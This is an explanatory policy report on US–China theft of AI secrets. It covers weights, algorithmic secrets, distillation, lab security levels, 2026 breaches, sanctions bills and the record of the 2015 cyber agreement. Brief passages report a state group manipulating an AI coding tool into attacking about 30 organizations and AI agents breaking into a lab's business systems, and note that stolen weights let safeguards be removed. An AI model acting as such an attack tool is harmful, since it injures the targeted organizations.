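# Theft of AI secrets and distrust between the United States and China

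## What can be taken from an AI developer, and what a promise not to take it would require

Companies in the United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence models, and American officials accuse the Chinese companies of building theirs partly with capabilities taken from American models. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, in a joint advisory, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

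This quarrel reflects a larger fear that someone will copy the American models outright, or the methods for making them. One possible remedy is a no-theft promise, a formal or informal agreement between the two states not to steal each other's AI secrets or support such theft. The two governments reached a broadly similar understanding about commercial hacking in 2015. Whether such a promise could work for AI depends first on what can be stolen.

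### Weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output comes close to what its developers want, and the resulting file holds nearly everything the model can do. Helen Toner, interim director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the file for one of today's leading models is probably several terabytes.

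A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to use it. The research organization RAND (2024) listed two other requirements: computing power and knowledge of the architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. By comparison, RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model at the time. The thief avoids that expense, needs no research team or months of work, and can then alter the model or remove its safeguards with nobody watching. For this reason, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a theft of powerful weights might leave a government much less able to respond to whatever followed.

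A model's weights can be stolen through a network intrusion, a bribed or disgruntled employee, a careless supplier or a physical break-in; RAND listed 38 methods in nine categories. The theft can be hard to notice because the original file stays in place. An owner with good monitoring has a fair chance of catching the copy on its way out, since several terabytes moving across a network are easier to spot than a short document, but detection is not assured. RAND also found that most advanced, state-grade intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of such operations they knew of never became public.

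None of this applies to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. RAND observed that guarding particular copies of the weights serves no purpose once the developer has published them. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, while the leading American companies do not release the weights of their best models. A mutual promise about weights would therefore protect much more American property than Chinese, and Beijing might want something more in exchange.

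### Algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building and training models. They include the design of a model, recipes for training it, ways of cleaning data, and tricks for running the finished product cheaply. RAND researchers took them up in a sequel to the 2024 study: Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over twelve months that compounds to a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A developer with a full year of such advances in hand could match a rival who lacked them while using roughly a third of the computing power, an attractive prospect for a country short of advanced chips. (The estimate covers all algorithmic progress, much of which researchers published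 freely, so it overstates what there was to steal.)

These secrets are hard to guard because they are small. Toner told the senators that many can be stated in a few sentences or even one, and researchers who change jobs often carry them in their heads between companies and countries. Participants in a RAND workshop thought that a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They worried most about human threats, and judged that even an amateur could exploit some of the weak points, such as former employees.

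Stolen weights can be used at once, but a stolen training recipe is useful only to an organization with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them might sell it to someone who has them. But the recipe remains valuable from one generation of models to the next, until others discover it independently or something better replaces it, which may take weeks or years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model using people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had obtained this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on.

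A developer may never learn that its know-how was taken. A conversation leaves no trace in a server log, and a rival whose next model shows the same improvement may have had the same idea independently. But digital theft of know-how is sometimes discovered, as it was in three cases that did not involve model weights. Toner described an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. She also described Linwei Ding, a Google employee who copied large volumes of confidential material, much of it about AI chips. A court found him guilty of economic espionage in January 2026. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to American developers.

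### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the "teacher". The student's developer doesn't have to break in to get these outputs, because the teacher's owner sells them to the public.

Take a simple question: a school needs 150 pens, and a shop sells them in boxes of 12; how many boxes must the school buy? Suppose that the weak model divides and answers 12.5. The strong model's answer runs: 150 divided by 12 is 12.5, the shop does not sell half boxes, so the school must buy 13. The distiller stores the question and this answer as a pair. In training, the weak model receives the question and assigns a probability to each successive word of the stored answer, and the training program shifts the model's weights slightly so that those words become more probable. If the model at first gives "13" a probability of 5%,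 its penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 3.0; once the probability has risen to 90%, the penalty is about 0.1. Over a whole collection of questions x and teacher's answers y, training searches for the student's weights θ that make the total penalty

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

as small as possible. One pair changes very little. After many thousands of them, about egg cartons and buses and cans of paint, the student will tend to round up in cases that it has never met.

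That formula includes the teacher's answers but not its weights. Very different sets of weights can produce the same answers, just as two pocket calculators with different circuits both give 56 for 7 times 8. The student can therefore differ from the teacher in size and architecture. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the legal scholar Sokhansanj (2026) describes the teacher as a black box to the distiller.

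Distillation once had a narrower meaning. In the version that Google researchers introduced in 2015, the student learned to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible outputs, which carries far more information than a single answer. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that today's practice amounts to making synthetic training data. The teacher's written reasoning is especially useful. Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, compared learning with and without it to learning mathematics from a book that shows every step and from one that prints only the final answers, according to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*. In the example above, a student that saw only "13" would find it harder to work out why. Many American developers therefore hide their models' full reasoning, and distillers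 try to extract it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, explains that distillers can also have the stronger model clean their training data or grade their own model's attempts.

How much a distiller gains depends partly on how many outputs it collects and how much computing power it has to train on them, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The distiller also needs a decent model already and the skill to do the rest of the training. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of that work, Toner testified, but cannot steal a model wholesale. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged in April 2026 that the copies sell for less but lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal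 US AI technology* (2026).

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google distills its large Gemini models into the faster Flash versions, and Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. The dispute is over distillation against the wishes or terms of the company whose model supplies the answers, which American officials call "adversarial" or "malicious". Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so Chinese distillers reach them through intermediaries and accounts under false identities, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

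The owner is more likely to notice distillation, since every question arrives at a server that the owner or a business partner runs. A single request for careful data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Anthropic says that it traced such campaigns to particular companies through network addresses and account records. But each developer sees only its own traffic. CNAS points out that a distiller who spreads the work over several providers shows each of them only a fragment. Cloud companies that resell the models also promise their customers privacy, and the owner can't see what customers do with the answers afterward.

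### Who does the taking

A promise between governments binds only governments, so its effect depends on who the thief is. RAND's researchers rank attackers by resources. The top rank is an intelligence service's highest-priority operation, with about a thousand people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A more routine state operation involves about a hundred people and $10 million over a year, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred of these annually. A strong criminal group might have ten professionals and $1 million. Such a group has no stake in any treaty and might well sell what it steals to a company or a state.

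A company can carry out distillation on its own, without spies, if it has accounts, money and engineers, and a government that promises not to steal has not promised to police its companies. The case is harder when the government knows what the company is doing. The three US agencies wrote that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web pointed out, the agencies alleged awareness, not direction, and qualified even that with "likely". If a promise doesn't specify whether a ministry that knows about a theft and does nothing has supported it, each side can decide the question in its own favor.

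China's government may also have growing reasons to order a theft itself. Andrew Lohn, a colleague of Toner's at Georgetown, made this case to a congressional commission in April 2026. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) argues that China had limited motives for stealing AI until recently, when the best models began to give a tactical advantage in finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had withheld one of these models, Mythos, from general release, so a foreign government would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold backlogs of thousands of unrepaired vulnerabilities, which are worth stealing too. Lohn added that businesses now write down for their AI systems the practical knowledge that engineers used to carry in their heads, so someone who broke into a company's network could steal more of it.

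Yet Lohn called the incentives mixed. Beijing blocks American AI services and had held back from buying American chips even when Washington allowed the sale. It worries about depending on foreign technology and about hidden behavior that a model's makers may have planted. Chinese developers, on Lohn's account, compete for users with cheap models that are good enough, and care less than American developers about being first. Reasoning from incentives cannot show that anyone has ordered the theft of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time). But it suggests that the motive now gaining strength is intelligence and military advantage, which a promise about commercial theft would not cover.

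### Three conditions for a promise

A no-theft promise is useful only if both sides agree on what it covers. Weights are easy to include, because the text can forbid each side to copy the other's files. For algorithmic secrets, the drafters would have to distinguish theft from hiring an engineer who knows them. Distillation may not count as theft at all. Lohn told the commission that it is uncertain whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. Sokhansanj argues that it is not theft under copyright, patent or trade secret law, though using false accounts to get around a ban may well be illegal. Washington can hardly expect Beijing to accept a definition of theft that American courts might reject. The two sides would also have to settle whether the promise covers spying for national security, which both practice.

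The parties also need a way to detect breaches and to attribute them, which means establishing who carried out a theft and whether a government ordered it or knew of it. A breach must also lead to a loss for the party that broke the promise. Suppose a theft brings a gain G, the victim has a chance p of detecting it and tracing it to the right government, and the thief then suffers a loss C. Keeping the promise is the better choice only when p × C exceeds G. If the victim would catch one theft in ten, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain. A promise that passes this test is a credible commitment, one that the other side has reason to believe because keeping it serves the promiser better than breaking it. The loss might be a penalty or the end of some benefit that the promiser values. In April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill that would publish a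 list of the entities responsible for extracting capabilities from American models and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Those sanctions would penalize distillation without any promise from China.

There are four main views on what to do. Many American security analysts think the United States should guard its secrets and not rely on Chinese promises. Others think a promise can hold if penalties back it, and cite the 2015 agreement as evidence. Beijing says the accusations are unfair and that what the Americans call theft is largely normal practice, and Western defenders of distillation agree on some points. Still others want the two countries to cooperate on the dangers AI poses to both without first settling the theft dispute.

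## The case for guarding secrets instead of relying on promises

Those who would not rely on any Chinese promise first point to how much China gains from theft. China cannot make enough advanced chips or legally buy the best ones, and a stolen model or training method makes up for part of the shortage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition between the two countries, cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that Chinese laboratories distill American models partly to compensate for this deficit.

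A state that broke a no-theft promise could also expect its theft to go unnoticed for a long time. Because the United States has more to steal, it would lose more than China would if the other side broke the promise. Washington should therefore make theft harder and more costly in ways that don't require Beijing's consent.

A promise not to steal is credible if p × C, the chance of tracing a theft times the penalty, exceeds the gain G. When the secrets are guarded, an attempt succeeds only with probability s, so the thief's expected gain is s × G, and the attempt is not worthwhile if p × C exceeds s × G. For example, if the victim traces one attempt in ten and better security lets only one in five succeed, the penalty has to exceed twice the gain instead of ten times. Signing an agreement does not by itself change any of these quantities, whereas monitoring raises p, sanctions raise C and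 better security lowers s.

Chhabra also told the senators that the Chinese Communist Party wants China to need nothing from abroad while other countries depend on it, so any bargain over technology lasts only until China can make its own. China's laws can also compel companies to share data and work with the intelligence services, which would weaken a company's promise too. He cited an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding tool into attacking about 30 organizations, including large technology companies. The campaign is good evidence that the Chinese state spies on such targets, but weaker evidence about whether Beijing would break a specific promise, since it had made none about AI.

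### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *AI Dialogue with China* shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. The paper supports talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms but advises the United States not to sign any formal agreement. It bases this advice on two treaties.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, after the others had spent a decade planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street blames both failures on the difficulty of verification and on how little countries lose by defecting. It thinks an AI treaty would fare worse, because a research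 program that obeys a treaty looks just like one that violates it, and nothing in AI can be counted the way tonnage can.

The naval analogy fits a no-theft promise badly. Japan left the treaty openly, giving its rivals two years' warning before its withdrawal took effect at the end of 1936. More important, the treaty kept its members from building ships, whereas a country that keeps a no-theft promise still builds models as fast as it can. If the other side withdraws, the faithful party has lost only what it gave in exchange for the promise and whatever its own spies might have taken in the meantime. The analogy supports only a narrow lesson, that the United States should not trade something it can't take back, such as advanced chips, for such a promise, and should guard its secrets just as closely afterward.

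The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer comparison, because it too dealt with conduct that a state can hide, and it had no inspections. But the United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, so the Soviet program did not exploit a restraint that the treaty had created. A theft of model weights also happens on the victim's own network rather than on the cheater's territory, where a secret weapons program would be, so the victim has at least a chance of noticing it.

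R Street was writing about limits on AI development, and its main worry was that the United States would hold back its own companies while a rival did not. A promise not to steal secrets doesn't restrict anyone's research, so an informal one is consistent with R Street's reasoning, as long as nobody relies on it.

### The lead that theft would erode

Anthropic describes two versions of 2028 to explain what it thinks is at stake. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American company releases a model with a dramatic new ability, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States has done little. Chinese models are only a few months behind and cheap enough to win customers around the world, and the Chinese military and its hacking units use them.

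The paper put the American lead in May 2026 at several months at least. Chinese developers stay that close, in Anthropic's view, because they have able researchers and two workarounds: they obtain restricted chips by smuggling them or renting them in foreign data centers, and they distill American models. Anthropic wants Congress to state plainly that distillation attacks are illegal and to help American laboratories share information about them with each other and the government. It supports talks with Chinese experts on safety but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. In a close race, it argues, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. (Dario Amodei, its chief executive, also argues that a lead would buy time to slow down.)

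Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrain, and Chinese models undercut its prices. The paper's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead also depends on closing both workarounds, and it doesn't separate their effects. Anthropic says only that curbing distillation could "materially extend" the lead.

### What guarding the weights would take

RAND's 2024 study of model weights is still the usual standard for judging laboratory security. It set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker. SL1 keeps out amateurs, and SL2 keeps out professionals looking for an easy target. A company at SL2 applies ordinary precautions thoroughly. It enforces good passwords and a second login step, secures its email, and keeps all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. SL2 offers no real protection against the company's own employees.

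SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal staff. Even authorized employees can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the company sets decoys for intruders. SL4 is meant to stop routine state operations. RAND wants the critical protections at this level built into hardware because it no longer trusts software for them. The company also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. Weights not in use for customers sit on a network with no outside connection, everyone who approaches them has an escort, and an intruder has to get through eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3.

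One SL4 measure, a limit on how fast data can leave the machine, shows why weights are easier to guard than ideas. Suppose a model's weights fill four terabytes and the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second. At about four bytes per token, that is enough to send customers 250,000 tokens of text a second. A thief using the whole channel would need four million seconds, or 46 days, to copy the weights, and customers would get nothing in the meantime. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them very useful and nearly free of cost, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The experts agreed far more on confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, but that technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

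A cap on outgoing data doesn't protect a training method that can be described in two sentences. In their sequel on algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways of stealing them and proposed five parallel levels of protection. They consider guarding these secrets harder than guarding weights, but not hopeless. The measures at their lower levels are close to good practice that many leading developers may already follow.

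### Where the companies stand

RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an assessment from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is not designed to withstand attacks by states. Lisa Thiergart gave a slightly lower estimate in the talk *Security*, saying that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few had begun on SL4, and some were much lower. Companies publish few details about their security, so both estimates are informed guesses.

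The companies claim little more in their own plans. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, compares these plans. Anthropic says it has put in place a security standard meant to stop most attackers, but the standard expressly excludes state programs that target the company. Google DeepMind only recommends SL4, even for the stage when AI does AI research with hardly any human involvement.

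Several intrusions in 2026 exposed security weaknesses. In April, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day it launched. Using a model does not give someone its weights, but Anthropic had meant to allow only a few outside partners to use this one.

In October, Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, broke into Anthropic. Its staff had tried for days and failed, but its AI agents got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that the agents reached salaries, job offers, transcripts of meetings and Slack messages, including messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said that the agents did not reach its source code,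 its weights or customers' conversations with Claude, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity, and that it cut them off the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger. Both companies had a financial interest in how serious the breach appeared, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post*, thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

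The same month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in the USB port of a television in the executives' meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Such a recorder can pick up conversations but cannot copy a model. In July, three researchers from the firm Hacktron had needed less than 72 hours and $3,000 worth of AI use to get from OpenAI's public developer forum into its internal code repository.

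Infobae concludes that each laboratory is like two companies, one that guards its models closely and another that handles payroll and internal messages with the same software as ordinary businesses. No one in these last three cases got near the weights, which suggests that the tighter security has some value. But algorithmic secrets are found in meetings, Slack messages and code, and there the intruders came close or got in. None of them needed a state's resources. Advocates of guarding secrets see this as further support for their position, because security works against startups, criminals and disloyal employees as well as against China, while a promise from Beijing would have prevented none of these incidents.

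### Punishing theft without an agreement

Better security does little against distillation, because the companies sell the answers that distillers collect, so the case here rests on penalties. Just Security argues that Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from distilling and face almost no consequences, and that only the US government can impose penalties large enough to change that.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, would penalize industrial-scale fraud, meaning false accounts and organized evasion, but not distillation itself. He argues that no one can enforce a ban on distillation, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that even a working ban would protect two or three large American companies at the expense of every other developer. He also expects less from enforcement than Anthropic does, because Chinese laboratories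 do serious research of their own and would still make progress without the fraud, though more slowly. In his view, Washington already has the legal powers it needs.

Many in Congress want new laws. The main proposal is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April. Within 180 days of its passage, the State Department would have to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from closed American models, who had sold them false accounts, and whether any government agency had materially helped. It would publish the offenders' names. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. The president could also freeze their American assets. Officials could infer an entity's purpose in extracting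 capabilities from circumstances, such as coordinated accounts or a burst of questions shortly before a rival model appeared.

The bill as introduced goes further than Fedasiuk would. It would count as an attack not only the use of false credentials or evasion of access controls, but also any breach of a company's terms of service, if those terms forbid training on the model's answers. An American company could then edit its terms to decide what its government may punish abroad. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants changes to protect legitimate research. Just Security adds that sanctions would burden American cloud companies with screening their customers and raise hard questions for American firms with products built on Chinese open-weight models.

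It is uncertain how much the penalties would hurt. The Entity List mainly cuts off American exports, and Chinese developers already cannot legally buy the best American chips. Freezing assets would go further by affecting payments and hosting. The bill lets the president decide whether to freeze them, and Just Security considers this discretion the bill's main source of leverage. Washington could hold off if the laboratories stopped and gave commitments that it could verify. The bill could therefore still lead to promises, though they would come from companies under threat.

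The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43 to 0 in April (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). It had still not become law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. Its best chance in 2026 was to be attached to the annual defense bill. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to that bill, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* does not name the model theft act among them. If the act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in chambers that Democrats will control. The unanimous committee vote suggests that they would find support.

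The chip measures are also relevant to theft, since thieves and distillers both need computing power. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely. Congress has shown less urgency about protecting the secrets themselves. A bill introduced in October would have a federal standards agency work with companies on ways to detect and prevent distillation, but the standards would be voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

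### Whether the locks can be good enough

All this assumes that a company can keep out a determined state, which may not be possible. Some experts RAND interviewed said that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading power, though others believed that SL3 would be enough against anyone. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and a massive investment. At that pace, a program begun in 2026 would finish in 2031, three years after Anthropic expects the contest to have taken shape. A company that pursued SL5 alone would also fall behind its rivals, because some of the measures slow research.

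The same essay says the problem can be solved if the government shares the cost and contributes its expertise, and RAND likewise expected that SL5 would need help from the national security agencies. Reaching only SL4 would still be useful, because a company at that level should defeat most of the hundred-odd routine operations that a leading power can mount in a year, and would force that power to use one of its few top-priority operations on the theft. Poor defenses would also weaken a promise, because a company can't report a breach it is unable to detect.

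## The case for a promise backed by penalties, and the record of the 2015 agreement

Supporters of a promise agree that secrets need guarding and that theft should be punished. But they argue that a threat of punishment works only if the other government can avoid it by stopping, since a government that expects sanctions whatever it does has little reason to stop. An agreement settles which acts will bring punishment, and it can make other benefits, such as summits and trade talks, depend on good behavior. Christopher Porter, then a strategist at the cybersecurity company FireEye, defended the 2015 agreement on roughly these lines in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (2017). He wrote that such agreements are meant to limit certain kinds of spying and that critics were wrong to expect them to end all spying.

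### When a government would keep its word

A government that considers only its own interest will keep a no-theft promise when

p × (P + V) > G.

As in the simpler test earlier, G is the gain from the theft and p is the chance that the victim detects and traces it. The loss C from that test is now split into P, the penalty, and V, the value of the cooperation that the thief would lose. They are separate because the victim chooses the penalty, while the value of cooperation depends on everything the two countries do together and can shrink for reasons unrelated to theft.

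In an invented example, a set of stolen weights would be worth $10 billion to the thief's government, sanctions would cost it $12 billion, and a breach would end cooperation worth $28 billion to it. The expected loss is then p × $40 billion. If relations sour over something else and the remaining cooperation is worth only $8 billion, the expected loss drops to p × $20 billion.

| Chance of detection and attribution (p) | Expected loss when relations are good | Expected loss when relations are poor |
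|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 25% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 75% | $30 billion | $15 billion |

With a gain of $10 billion, the promise holds in good times if p is above 25%, but in bad times p has to be above 50%. If the two countries had no cooperation to lose and relied on sanctions alone, p would have to be above 83%.

This sum includes only the losses China would avoid by not stealing, because a tariff it pays either way gives it no reason to stop.

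### Triolo's red lines

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, has suggested including model theft in an understanding between the two governments. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes his proposal for the AI dialogue that followed the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. Triolo thinks the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments define red lines, acts they agree in advance to treat as unacceptable. He does not expect it to produce arms control. His list covers AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and the use of AI by third parties.

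Putting model theft on the same list as biosecurity would raise V, because a government caught stealing might lose biosecurity talks that protect its own population. It would also mean that any dispute over a theft could disrupt those talks.

MacCarthy and Schonander think Triolo asks too much for now. They want technical experts from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without trading concessions, and would leave discussion of red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Their model is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government thought this restraint wise for its own reasons, so neither was relying on the other. A no-theft promise can't work that way, because a country gains nothing from leaving its rival's secrets alone unless it gets something in return.

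A penalty can destroy the cooperation whose loss was supposed to deter theft. In August 2026, as Washington considered action against Chinese AI companies, Triolo told CTV News that Chinese retaliation could scuttle both the AI dialogue and the meeting between Trump and Xi planned for September. After such a round of punishment and retaliation, the thief would have less to lose by stealing again.

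### How Washington got the 2015 agreement

The 2015 agreement is the best evidence on whether such a promise can work. Washington obtained it after more than two years of pressure. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant publicly traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying weakened Washington's position later that year. But in May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for stealing secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the assets of people and organizations involved in serious cyberattacks.

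That summer, news reports said that the administration was ready to use the order against Chinese state-owned enterprises and senior officials. On September 16, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. The formula would predict this, because China faced a penalty that looked real and stood to lose an event it valued. But the summit no longer gave Washington leverage after Xi had flown home.

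The presidents announced the result on September 25. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would carry out or "knowingly support" the "cyber-enabled" theft of intellectual property, a term that also covered trade secrets and companies' other confidential information. The commitment covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

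At the press conference, Obama called this a "common understanding" and said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain anyway (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015). By his account, then, the clause required no change in American conduct. The clause named no penalty, but Spetalnick and Martina (2015) reported in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* that Obama threatened sanctions the same day against Chinese hackers who persisted.

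The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side had answered, and a hotline would handle disputes over the requests. A separate group of senior experts would discuss norms for states' conduct online. None of these bodies was responsible for deciding whether either side had broken the no-theft clause. Porter argues that private security companies helped by publishing evidence of whether the hacking had declined, but he leaves it to governments to hold violators to account.

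Diplomats followed up through the ministers' dialogue, which met in December 2015 and June 2016, agreed on guidelines for requesting help, and ran practice exercises. China's Ministry of Public Security reported in August 2016 that the hotline was working, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. China made a similar deal with Britain within a month of the American one, and in November 2015 the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, accepted the norm against stealing intellectual property by hacking. A Chinese breach would then also break a promise to countries outside its dispute with Washington, though the G20 attached no penalty either.

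An AI promise would need similar contacts between agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, the bodies with the expertise to evaluate advanced models are not the ones with authority. It warns that an endorsement by the two leaders would then create a channel for talking but no lasting process. This split is a bigger obstacle to an agreement on model safety than to a no-theft promise, because the police and intelligence services that dealt with hacking in 2015 can investigate a break-in at an AI company as they would any other.

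### What FireEye counted

Nearly everyone cites FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) on whether the agreement worked. The company reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving the Chinese state, covering February 2013 to May 2016. It identified 262 network compromises, which it defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were on American networks and 80 were on networks in 25 other countries.

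FireEye plotted the number of active compromises each month but printed no figures on the graph, so the published numbers are other people's readings of it. Segal gives 60 for the first month and fewer than ten for the last. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) puts the peak at just over 70. The other figures below come from *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a master's thesis by an American naval officer.

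| Month | Active compromises, all countries (approximate) |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 |
| September 2013 | just over 70 |
| December 2014 | 35 |
| August 2015 | 15 |
| September 2015 (agreement) | 10 |
| May 2016 | 3 |

The decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. On these readings, about nine-tenths of the fall from the peak had happened by September 2015. FireEye concluded that the agreement was one point in a series of changes that had begun years earlier. The company noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment.

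Chua gives the agreement more credit. Active compromises fell by 57% between December 2014 and August 2015, and by 70% between September 2015 and May 2016, so he argues that the agreement sped up the decline. He also finds that the count varied less from month to month afterward. But the 70% decline was a drop of only seven compromises, compared with 20 in the earlier period, and a handful of undiscovered intrusions would reverse the comparison. The smaller monthly changes are also weak evidence, because a count that stays below ten can't vary by much.

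The monthly figures add up to far more than 262, so FireEye must have counted each compromise in every month that it stayed active. The graph therefore does not show how many new break-ins occurred. It also becomes less reliable toward the end, because skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years. A study published in June 2016 could not include an intrusion from that spring that was discovered in 2017, so such intrusions would be missing from the months after the agreement.

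FireEye saw only what its own products, services and investigations revealed. It doubted that Beijing directed all 72 groups to the same degree, because Chinese hackers include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. Its count of intrusions also does not separate commercial theft from political and military spying, which the agreement permitted. Neither a lower count nor a new intrusion therefore proves whether China complied. Thirteen groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company. Others entered four companies connected with semiconductors, though FireEye saw no theft there.

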